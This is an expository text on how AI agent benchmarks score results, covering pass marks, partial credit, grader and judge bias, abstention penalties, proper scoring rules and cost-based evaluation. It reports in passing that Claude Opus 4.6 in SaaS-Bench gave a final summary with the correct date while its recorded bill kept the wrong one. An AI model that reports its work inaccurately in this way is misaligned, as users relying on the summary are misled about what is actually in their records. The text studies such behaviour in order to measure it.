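Higher variance lowers the result, and A scores 0.42 while B scores 0.325. But an agent that sometimes succeeds always ranks above one that never does, because every success adds utility.

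### Luck

A score based on outcomes can reward a bad decision that happened to turn out well. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, discusses a system that decides which insurance claims need a specialist. A claim that looks routine may become complicated for reasons no one could have foreseen, and a claim the system mishandled may still settle without trouble. If the test's labels are based on what happened later, they reflect luck as well as the quality of the decision.

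Averaging over trials reduces the luck that changes from one trial to the next, such as the model's sampling or a slow server, but it can't remove luck that is fixed in the task. Suppose that 30% of claims with certain features become complicated, that sending a routine claim to a specialist costs $1,000, and that failing to send a complicated one costs $10,000. Sending such a claim has an expected cost of $0.7 \times \$1{,}000 = \$700$, and not sending it has an expected cost of $0.3 \times \$10{,}000 = \$3{,}000$, so sending it is the better decision. If the benchmark contains only one such claim, and that claim happened to settle quietly, an agent that sends it will look wrong in every trial, however many are run. With a thousand different claims of this kind, about 300 would have become complicated, and sending them all would have the lower average cost.

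Helzner recommends a second kind of evaluation, which compares the agent's choices with a stated standard such as expected utility. An evaluator could vary the probability that a claim becomes complicated and check whether the agent sends it to a specialist more readily as the risk rises. This requires no record of later outcomes. But it tests only whether the agent's decisions are consistent with the standard. A consistent agent can still estimate the probabilities wrongly, and the expected score would include the resulting losses.

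## Scoring the quality of a finished task

Expected-utility theory requires evaluators to compare guaranteed results with gambles, but benchmark designers usually score whatever a program or a judge can measure instead. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents control their running time, uses tasks from 18 current benchmarks and lists what each grader returns. Eleven define a rule for passing, and the other seven report only a graded score. A difference of 0.1 in expected score therefore means different things on different benchmarks.

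### What a difference of 0.1 means

The simplest scoring rule is pass or fail. Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal, scores a trial 1 if the task's tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent whose expected score is 0.1 higher succeeds, on average, in ten more trials per hundred. The score doesn't measure how good the passing solutions are or how close the failed ones came to passing.

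Some tests measure a quantity and compare it with a pass mark. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query, and the new query passes if it runs within a time limit. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) points out that the test measures the running time and then discards it. A gain of 0.1 in expected score on this task means that ten more trials in every hundred meet the limit, but the queries may be only slightly faster. If the limit is 1 second and an agent's queries always take 1.01 seconds, making them 2% faster raises its expected score from 0 to 1.

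Partial credit measures how many of a task's subgoals the agent completes. ProgramBench, for example, asks agents to rebuild a program and scores the share of hidden tests that the copy passes. A gain of 0.1 in expected score means that the agent passes another tenth of the tests on average. It may pass a few more tests in every trial, or it may pass all of them in one trial out of ten where it used to pass none.

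Designers can also give subgoals different weights. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) scores agents that repair faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. An agent gets 0.20 for detecting the fault in time and 0.30 for naming its category. Naming a closely related category instead earns 35% of the 0.30, or about 0.1.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, use a longer rubric, with 2,159 items across 300 tasks that range from scheduling to video editing. The score of a trial is

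$$s = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}}).$$

Completion is the weighted credit the agent earns on the rubric items. Safety is 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action, such as emailing an unauthorised recipient, and 1 otherwise. Robustness is the share of failing tool types that the agent recovers from, or 1 if no failures are injected. The main experiments injected none, so robustness was always 1, and a trial that broke no rule still scored 0.20 even if it completed nothing. Between two safe trials, a difference of 0.1 in score corresponds to a difference of 0.125 in completion.

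Other tasks produce a quantity that can be used directly as the score. PostTrainBench has agents train a small language model and scores the accuracy of the result. On its set of 1,319 maths problems, a gain of 0.1 means about 132 more correct answers. That gain may matter more at some levels than at others, because going from 0.85 to 0.95 removes two thirds of the errors, while going from 0.30 to 0.40 removes one seventh. YC-Bench scores an agent by the money left in a simulated company that starts with $200,000, so a difference of 0.1 is a negligible ten cents.

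To put such quantities on one scale, a designer can compare them with a baseline $J_{\text{base}}$ and a human or expert reference $J_{\text{ref}}$. If the agent achieves $J$, two common scores are

$$s_{\text{linear}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{base}}}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{base}}}, \qquad s_{\log} = \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}.$$

The linear and logarithmic scales both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference. Suppose an expert makes a program four times as fast and an agent makes it twice as fast. The agent scores $(2-1)/(4-1) = 0.33$ on the linear scale and $\log 2/\log 4 = 0.50$ on the logarithmic one. A gain of 0.1 on the linear scale is a tenth of the difference in speed between the baseline and the expert's version, while the same gain on the logarithmic scale multiplies the speed by $4^{0.1} \approx 1.15$, whatever the speed was before.

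### Changing the scale

As with utilities, converting every score from $S$ to $aS + b$, with $a$ above 0, leaves agents in the same order, because it only multiplies the gaps between their expected scores by $a$. The order can change if $a$ differs between tasks. Suppose agent C scores 0.5 and 0.4 on two tasks and agent D scores 0.4 and 0.6, so D leads on average. Multiplying scores on the first task by 3 puts C ahead, with a total of 1.9 to D's 1.8. Normalising each task against its own reference also changes the weights, giving more weight to tasks on which the reference barely beats the baseline.

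This can badly distort a benchmark. In SWE-fficiency, a code optimisation benchmark, the expert's speedup on one task was only 1.001. Dong and colleagues calculate that this task would make up a third of the total if the logarithmic score had no cap, so they exclude tasks with weak references and cap the score at 3.

A curved or stepped conversion of scores can reverse the order of two agents even on a single task. If agent A always scores 0.60, and agent B scores 1 in 65% of trials and 0 in the rest, B has the higher expected score before conversion (0.65 against 0.60), but A can have the higher one afterward.

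| Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Square of the score | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Square root of the score | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Pass mark of 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, A passes every time and B passes 65% of the time. With a pass mark of 0.7, A never passes, but B still passes 65% of the time because it always gets either the lowest or the highest possible score.

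Pass marks and graded scores are closely related. For a score between 0 and 1,

$$E[S] = \int_0^1 P(S \ge t)\, dt,$$

so the expected score is the agent's pass rate averaged over every possible pass mark. A passes at every mark up to 0.60 and at none above it, which gives 0.60. B passes 65% of the time at every mark above 0, which gives 0.65. If one agent passed at least as often as another at every mark, no increasing scoring rule could put it behind. A and B change places because each has the higher pass rate over part of the range.

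Real agents often keep the same ranking. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) rescored existing trials from three benchmarks whose tasks each have several checks: HarveyAI-Lab (legal work), TheAgentCompany (office work) and τ²-Bench.

| Benchmark | All checks pass | Average share of checks passed | At least half pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
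| τ²-Bench | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit give agents very different scores but rank them almost identically. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings range from 0.975 to 1.000, where 1 means the rankings match. However, HarveyAI-Lab had only five agents and τ²-Bench seven, and Krsteski and colleagues warn against generalising from so few.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found much larger effects. They compared eight agents, which used the same scaffold with different models, on SWE-fficiency and another code-optimisation benchmark, GSO. GSO passes a correct program if it is at least as fast as the expert's. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's to get a ratio $r_i$ for each task, raises any ratio below 0.001 to that floor, and takes the harmonic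 mean over $N$ tasks:

$$\frac{N}{\sum_i 1/r_i}.$$

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings put 9 of the 28 pairs of agents in different orders, and the agent with GPT-5 came seventh on GSO but second on SWE-fficiency. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their scoring rules, so Chen and colleagues also applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results. Six pairs were still in a different order from the GSO ranking.

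Ranking agents by the harmonic mean is the same as ranking them by the average of $-1/r_i$, which is a steeply curved scoring rule. An agent's penalty on a task is 1 if it matches the expert and 0.5 if it is twice as fast, but 1,000 if its ratio is at the floor. The ten worst of the 498 tasks supplied between 58.5% and 82.8% of each agent's total penalty. When Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, which capped the penalty per task at 2, six of the eight agents changed rank and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth.

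### Choosing a pass mark

Ye and colleagues tested how much their pass mark affects their ranking of 14 models. They normally pass a trial if it scores at least 0.75, and rank the models by pass^3, the share of tasks that a model passes in all three trials. They recomputed the ranking with other pass marks and compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so if there are no ties, the approximate number of reversed pairs can be calculated from the correlation.

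| Pass mark | Kendall correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | Reversed pairs out of 91 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 12 |

Ye and colleagues call the ranking stable near 0.75, which seems fair. But the correlation doesn't show which pairs of models changed places, so it is less reassuring for someone choosing between two models ranked next to each other.

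They also varied the weight of completion in the score, $\alpha$, from 0.5 to 1, with robustness taking the rest. The ranking by average score hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.93, but the correlation for pass^3 fell to 0.78 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The pass^3 ranking changed more because the weight affects how much completion a trial needs to pass, even though the pass mark stays at 0.75. Robustness was always 1, so a safe trial passes if $\alpha\, s_{\text{completion}} + (1 - \alpha) \ge 0.75$. That requires a completion of 0.50 when $\alpha = 0.5$, about 0.69 when $\alpha = 0.8$, and 0.75 when $\alpha = 1$.

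A pass mark also stops separating agents once they all clear it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with open-ended scores. Dong and colleagues sorted its top ten models into tiers, grouping models whose results were statistically indistinguishable. Using contest scores, they found three tiers. When they instead counted any result at least as good as the median human's as a pass, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fell into one tier. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newest models, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then failed every contest.

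Their logarithmic score, capped at 3, restored the three tiers because it gives credit for results above the human reference. They also reran some Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the quantities that the tests discard. On one task, three models passed every trial, but Claude Opus 5's median program was 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, while the other two models' were only 1.3 times as fast. But graded scores don't always separate agents better. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, the pass-or-fail rule gave four tiers and the graded score gave three, because few agents had reached the reference and a few extreme results made the averages less precise.

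### When the grader is wrong

Random noise in a grader tends to cancel out over many trials because it raises some scores and lowers others. Bias shifts scores in a consistent direction, so running more trials makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

A pass mark can turn random grading errors into bias. Suppose a grader raises or lowers A's score of 0.60 by 0.15, with equal probability. The average is still 0.60. But with a pass mark of 0.7, A passes half its trials instead of none, and with a pass mark of 0.5, it passes half instead of all.

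Random mistakes on a pass-or-fail task shift the average too. If a grader accepts a share $a$ of bad results and rejects a share $r$ of good ones, an agent with a true success rate of $p$ has an observed pass rate of

$$q = p(1-r) + (1-p)a = a + (1 - a - r)\,p.$$

If a grader passes 10% of failed attempts and fails 10% of successful ones, agents with true success rates of 0.90 and 0.80 have expected scores of 0.82 and 0.74. The gap shrinks, but the agents' order stays the same as long as both error rates are the same for each agent and add up to less than 1. If the grader makes more mistakes in one agent's favour, the order can reverse.

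Dong and colleagues rechecked the patches of the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, using stricter tests from another project. For the median agent, 17.7% of the passing patches failed the stricter tests, and the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. If two agents at the ends of that range each had a pass rate of 80%, their corrected rates would be about 71% and 61%. That gap of about 10 percentage points is larger than the 3.6 points that separated the top ten agents.

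The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Dong and colleagues found that deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The stricter tests revealed more about larger differences. Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, and afterwards only five agents remained in the leading group.

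Tests can also reject good work. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. A test that requires the agent to look up the booking, then the customer's profile, then change the booking would fail an agent that sensibly skipped the profile. Microsoft's grader instead compares the final records with the expected ones. It uses a language model only to check whether the agent told the guest that the request depends on availability.

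Measurement noise matters most when the effect is small. Chen and colleagues reran the experts' optimised programs three times on each of four types of machine. In SWE-Perf, a third code-optimisation benchmark, the median change in running time was only 0.03%, while the standard deviation of a typical task's measurements was 1.41 percentage points. Only 11 of its 140 optimised programs met the benchmark's own standard in all 12 reruns. In SWE-fficiency, where the median reduction was 56%, 411 of 498 did.

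Language models used as judges can be accurate on average and still biased on particular questions. Ye and colleagues compared their judges with human scores on 300 rubric items and found exact agreement on 95%. They also gave a language model a whole transcript and the grading code, and asked it to find rule violations. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that fixed rule-based checks had found, and human reviewers confirmed all 12. When the model was also given the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Nearly all the errors favoured the agents, so averaging repeated judgements would not remove them.

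Judges may also favour models from their own company. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both as the competing agents and as the judges of each pair of trials. The judges disagreed about the winner in 23% of comparisons. Each chose its own family's agent in 18% of comparisons and the other's in 5%. Both still chose the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias affected close comparisons but not the overall winner. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, switching judges did change the leader in average score on one set of tasks, but the new leader was ahead by only 0.005.

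Podivilov and colleagues also measured how much their scores vary when the same configuration is run repeatedly. They ran one configuration, built on the model GLM-5.1, five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Their quality index is the plain average of six components: five scores from a language-model judge and the pass rate on formal verification, which consists of tests and other fixed checks. The index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94.

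Formal verification made up one sixth of the index but accounted for 60.5% of its variance. Each of the 32 combinations of scenario and user was run five times, and 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. The imbalance is partly because verification is pass or fail, whereas the judge can give intermediate marks. A single changed verdict moves the pass rate by 3.1 points and the index by about 0.5.

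Podivilov and colleagues attribute most of the variance to the agent, which completes some tasks only sometimes. That's the most likely explanation, but the agent redid the work in each run, so the experiment can't rule out tests that give different results on the same work. Grading saved trials repeatedly, as *MM-ToolSandBox* did, would separate these two sources of variance. The small variance in the judge's scores also doesn't show that the scores are right, since a judge with a constant bias would look just as stable.

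### Credit for unfinished work

The best argument for partial credit is that it gets more information from each trial. At HarveyAI-Lab's pass rate of 0.2%, an agent completes about two of the 1,000 tasks, so a couple of lucky trials could decide its rank. The average share of checks passed, by contrast, draws on about 60,000 checks. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, trials that score 0 under the pass-or-fail rule pass between 52% and 66% of their test cases on average, depending on the agent. The stronger agents are near the top of that range, and pass-or-fail scoring hides this difference.

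Critics object that partial credit rewards work nobody can use. In *SaaS-Bench*, the top model earned 43.9% of the available credit but completed only 3.8% of the tasks. On one task, processing an expense claim in three business applications, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 even though it dated the bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It detected the error and tried to correct it, but didn't check that the correction had worked. Its final summary gave the right date, so anyone who relied on it would have had a false record in the accounts.

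Weights can also misstate how much a mistake matters. In another task, the same model had to record invoices for a company but registered the company's contact person as the customer. The check for the customer was worth 1 of 33 points, but because later checks searched for invoices under the company's name, the model lost 10 points in all. That may be fair if someone has to redo the invoices, but harsh if they can move them in a minute.

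Partial credit should be better than all-or-nothing scoring at separating weak agents, but worse at separating strong ones. Suppose a task has 12 checks and an agent passes each one independently with probability $p$. Its expected partial credit is $p$, and its chance of completing the task is $p^{12}$. Raising $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.04 to the partial credit but lifts the completion rate from 0.54 to 0.89. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.50 adds 0.10 to the partial credit but leaves the completion rate below 0.001. Real checks are rarely independent, as the invoices show, but the general pattern should still hold.

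The score to use as the expected utility depends on what happens to the unfinished work. If an employee will check and complete it, an agent that does 80% of a task may save most of the effort. If the agent works unattended, the same result may be worthless, or worse than leaving the records alone. *Bank-World* reports both the average score with partial credit and the rate of full passes, and gives 0 to any trial that fails a mandatory requirement. Under that rule, incomplete results can still receive different scores, but an agent can't make up for an unacceptable error by doing the rest of the task well.

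## Scoring errors, abstentions and costs

If an unacceptable error scores 0, it gets the same score as doing nothing. Suppose one agent pays an invoice into the wrong account, while another reports that it couldn't find the right account. Pass-or-fail scoring gives both of them 0, although only the first has lost anyone money.

Agent B scores 1 in 65% of trials and 0 in the other 35%. If each failure does harm that the evaluator counts as −1, B's expected score becomes

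$$0.65 \times 1 + 0.35 \times (-1) = 0.30,$$

which is half of A's certain 0.60. Much less harm would be enough to put A ahead. If a failure costs $c$, B's expected score is $0.65 - 0.35c$, which drops below 0.60 once $c$ exceeds about 0.14. If B instead noticed when it was about to fail and stopped without doing damage, it would keep its 0.65 and its lead.

### The confidence-target rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a scoring rule that makes stopping worthwhile when an answer is too likely to be wrong. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score from giving it is $p - L(1-p)$. This is above 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when

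$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

An evaluator who wants answers only when $p$ exceeds some threshold $t$ sets $t = L/(1+L)$ and solves for the penalty, which gives $L = t/(1-t)$. With that penalty, the expected score from answering is

$$p - \frac{t}{1-t}(1-p) = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive above the threshold and negative below it.

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, its expected score for answering is $0.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ points when $t = 0.75$, so it should answer. When $t = 0.9$, its expected score is $0.8 - 9 \times 0.2 = -1$, so it should abstain.

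Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for every question also state the threshold, and that established benchmarks adopt the rule. Ordinary pass-or-fail scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is 0 and a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, one of the nine, an agent scores 0 whether it submits a wrong patch or admits that it found no fix.

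Researchers express the same rule on three scales. Some penalise errors, others reward abstention, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which the expected score from answering is $p - t$. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, the three scales are as follows.

| Scale | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
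| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Each row is a linear conversion of the others, so all three rank agents identically at any single threshold, but their rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several thresholds. On the penalty scale, the penalty for a mistake is nine times as large at $t = 0.9$ as at $t = 0.5$, but on the scale in the last row it is only 1.8 times as large. An agent that answers recklessly at high thresholds therefore falls much further behind on the penalty scale.

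### Rankings that change with the penalty

The follow-up paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |

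o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini makes so many fewer mistakes that it scores higher with any error penalty above about 0.08. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from declining to guess rather than knowing less. When instructed never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. With a penalty of 1, both models score below 0, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score higher than either.

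*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied a penalty of 4, and therefore a threshold of 0.8, to commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. Google's Gemini system had the highest accuracy, at 96.8% compared with 94.8% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's system ranked first under the penalty, scoring 0.862 to Gemini's 0.793.

About two thirds of that gap comes from a special rule for the 18 of 1,000 questions whose answers were not in the documents. On these questions, do Rosario and colleagues counted any answer as an error, even a true one, arguing that customers buy such systems to get answers from their own documents. The Gemini system answered in 53 of 54 trials on these questions, and 33 of the answers were true. Without the rule, the scores would have been roughly 0.87 and 0.85. The difference between the two systems also narrowly missed statistical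 significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. The study was written by employees of CustomGPT.ai, a competitor whose own system came third by either measure.

None of these systems was told about the penalty, so the results show how the products behave by default. A fairer test of judgement would tell the model the penalty for a mistake.

### What models do when told the rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the threshold stated after each question. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below 0 and would have done better by never answering. This suggests overconfidence, because a model that accurately estimated its chance of being right, and answered only when that chance exceeded the threshold,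 could expect to score at least 0.

The same experiment shows how a scoring rule can affect what developers build. Kalai and colleagues added a check in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, the check reduced every model's errors but also its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the check. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it helped all four models at every penalty tested.

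Smaller models did much worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the stakes by moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did not increase abstention. It lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

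Moon also looked for decisions that contradict each other. A model that follows the rule, and whose confidence in its answer stays the same, never declines a question at one threshold and then answers it at a higher one. The 12 versions did this on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one did it on 40%. In another test, Moon showed the models their own answers with a stated probability that each was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. Their decisions still barely changed with the threshold. At least some of the models seem to have trouble applying the rule, not only estimating how likely they are to be right.

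Models can also respond to the wrong part of the rule. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announced different payoffs to GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. If a wrong answer costs $\beta$ and abstaining earns $\gamma$, answering is worthwhile when $p - \beta(1-p) > \gamma$, or

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{1 + \beta}.$$

The middle column below applies this formula to three of their schemes.

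| Payoffs for right, wrong, abstain | Answer only if $p$ exceeds | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 0.994 | 42.5% |
| +1, −1, +40 | never answer | 28.5% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 should have made the model abstain on almost every question, yet its error rate barely changed. A large reward for abstaining had some effect, but much less than it should have. The model still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right, even though each one scored at least 39 points less than abstaining.

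A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. The scaffold estimates the probability that an answer is right, often from the model's own assessment, and releases the answer only if that estimate exceeds $t$. This filter is part of the agent, so the expected score includes its effect. In Moon's tests, such a filter did release fewer answers as the stakes rose, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, it clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction.

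Filters need graded examples similar to the questions they will be used on, though. When Moon calibrated the filter on general trivia and applied it to PopQA, it scored lower than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to select answers from the open model Qwen3-14B. On trivia questions like those in its training data, it released more answers than a simpler filter (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). On a second dataset, it also scored lower than always abstaining.

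Scores also depend on what the grader counts as an abstention. Many replies hedge without declining to answer. For one model in Moon's study, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" counted 1%. With a penalty of 3, changing a reply's label from "abstained" to "wrong" lowers its score by 3 points, so the definition of an abstention can affect scores more than the differences between agents do.

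### Scoring a stated probability

An agent's decision to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above the threshold. Forecasting agents report the probability itself, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass by June, so the scoring rule should reward them for reporting the probability they actually believe.

One obvious rule, scoring each forecast by how close it is to the outcome, fails this test. The score is $1 - |q - y|$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has a true probability of 0.7, the expected score is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest when the agent claims certainty ($q = 1$).

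The Brier score squares the distance instead. It is usually a loss, $(q-y)^2$, for which lower is better. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score for which higher is better. If the event has probability $p$, the expected score is

$$E[S] = 1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is 0 if $q = p$ and lowers the score otherwise. An honest report therefore has a higher expected score than any other. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the two rules compare as follows.

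| Stated probability | Expected score, distance | Expected score, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The Brier score is closely related to the confidence-target rule. Suppose an agent that states $q$ answers at every threshold below $q$ and abstains at every threshold above it. On the scale used by Terven and colleagues, an answer at threshold $t$ scores $y - t$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the agent's score is

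$$\int_0^q (y - t)\,dt = qy - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{y}{2} - \frac{(q-y)^2}{2}.$$

The term $y/2$ doesn't depend on the forecast, and the rest is minus half the Brier loss. Evaluators who use the Brier score in effect give equal weight to every possible threshold. Those who know their threshold, say because a false alarm does three times as much harm as a correct alarm does good, may prefer to score decisions at that threshold alone.

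A good Brier score requires more than calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and has an expected score of 0.75. Another forecaster, who says 90% before days with a 90% chance of rain and 10% before days with a 10% chance, is also calibrated but has an expected score of 0.91. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that answers every question wrongly has no calibration error if it states 0% confidence each time.

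Another proper rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes are penalized much more heavily than under the Brier score, where the maximum penalty is 1 point. Metaculus, a platform for forecasting competitions, bases its scores on the logarithmic rule.

Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points. These results show that bots can now give useful probabilities on questions whose answers no one can look up, so the poor threshold-following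 of the small open models looks less like a limit on AI systems in general. They don't show that any single bot matches a professional, because each team's forecasts were combined, which partly cancels individual errors.

### Errors, delay and abstention in dollars

Points for right and wrong answers leave out what the agent costs to run. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, convert everything into dollars. The reward for one query is

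$$r = -C - \lambda_E\, e - \lambda_A\, a - \lambda_D\, d.$$

Here $C$ is the cost of running the model and $d$ is the delay in seconds. The symbol $e$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if the system abstains and 0 otherwise. The three $\lambda$s are the prices of an error, an abstention and a second of delay. The best system has the highest expected reward, or equivalently the lowest expected cost.

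Each price is a point of indifference, like the gambles that define a utility function. The price of an error is the sum that would leave the organisation using the system indifferent between having both the error and the money and having neither. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs over $100, while delay might cost $1 a minute. An error in a shop's search engine may cost only $1, but even a tenth of a second's delay drives customers away.

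The prices also determine when an agent should hand a task back. If running costs and delay are the same either way, answering has an expected cost of $\lambda_E(1-p)$ and abstaining costs $\lambda_A$, so the agent should answer when

$$p > 1 - \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_E}.$$

If an error costs $100 and passing the task to an employee costs $25, the threshold is 0.75. This is the same confidence-target rule, except that the price of help sets the threshold instead of an examiner choosing it. If an abstention costs as much as an error, the agent should always try.

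Zellinger and Thomson used their formula to compare six models on difficult maths problems. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, cost more and take longer. When delay cost nothing, they were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01. At $10 per minute of delay, equivalent to a wage of $600 an hour, that threshold rose to $10.

They also tested cascades, in which a small model answers when it is confident and passes the remaining questions to a large one. The large model alone usually did better, even when an error cost only $0.10. But a cascade that started with the open model Llama 3.1 405B beat the large model alone when an error cost up to $10,000, although Llama was comparatively weak by itself. A cascade's performance depended on how well the first model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

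Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should usually use the most capable model available, because mistakes cost far more than computing. That seems right for single questions, where the models' costs differ by cents. An agent that works for hours can cost many dollars per trial, which brings the cost of computing closer to the cost of mistakes.

### Cost per success

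A simpler measure needs no price for errors. Cost-of-pass, introduced by Erol, El and colleagues (2025) in *Cost-of-Pass*, divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate:

$$\text{cost-of-pass} = \frac{C}{R}.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $R$, one success takes an average of $1/R$ attempts, so the average cost per correct result is $C/R$. Erol and colleagues found that small models gave the lowest cost-of-pass on basic arithmetic tasks, large models on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models on complex quantitative problems. On the complex problems, the lowest available cost-of-pass had roughly halved every few months. Techniques such as asking a model several times and taking the majority answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost.

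Cost-of-pass and priced errors can recommend different systems. Suppose one system costs $0.01 per task and makes errors on 20% of tasks, while another costs $0.21 and makes errors on 10%. If an error costs $\lambda_E$, their expected costs per task are

$$0.01 + 0.20\,\lambda_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.21 + 0.10\,\lambda_E.$$

The more expensive system costs $0.20 more per task but makes one fewer error in every ten tasks. Avoiding an error therefore costs $2, so this system is the better choice if an error costs more than that.

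| Price of an error | Cheaper system, cost per task | Dearer system, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.11 | $0.26 |
| $2 | $0.41 | $0.41 |
| $10 | $2.01 | $1.21 |
| $100 | $20.01 | $10.21 |

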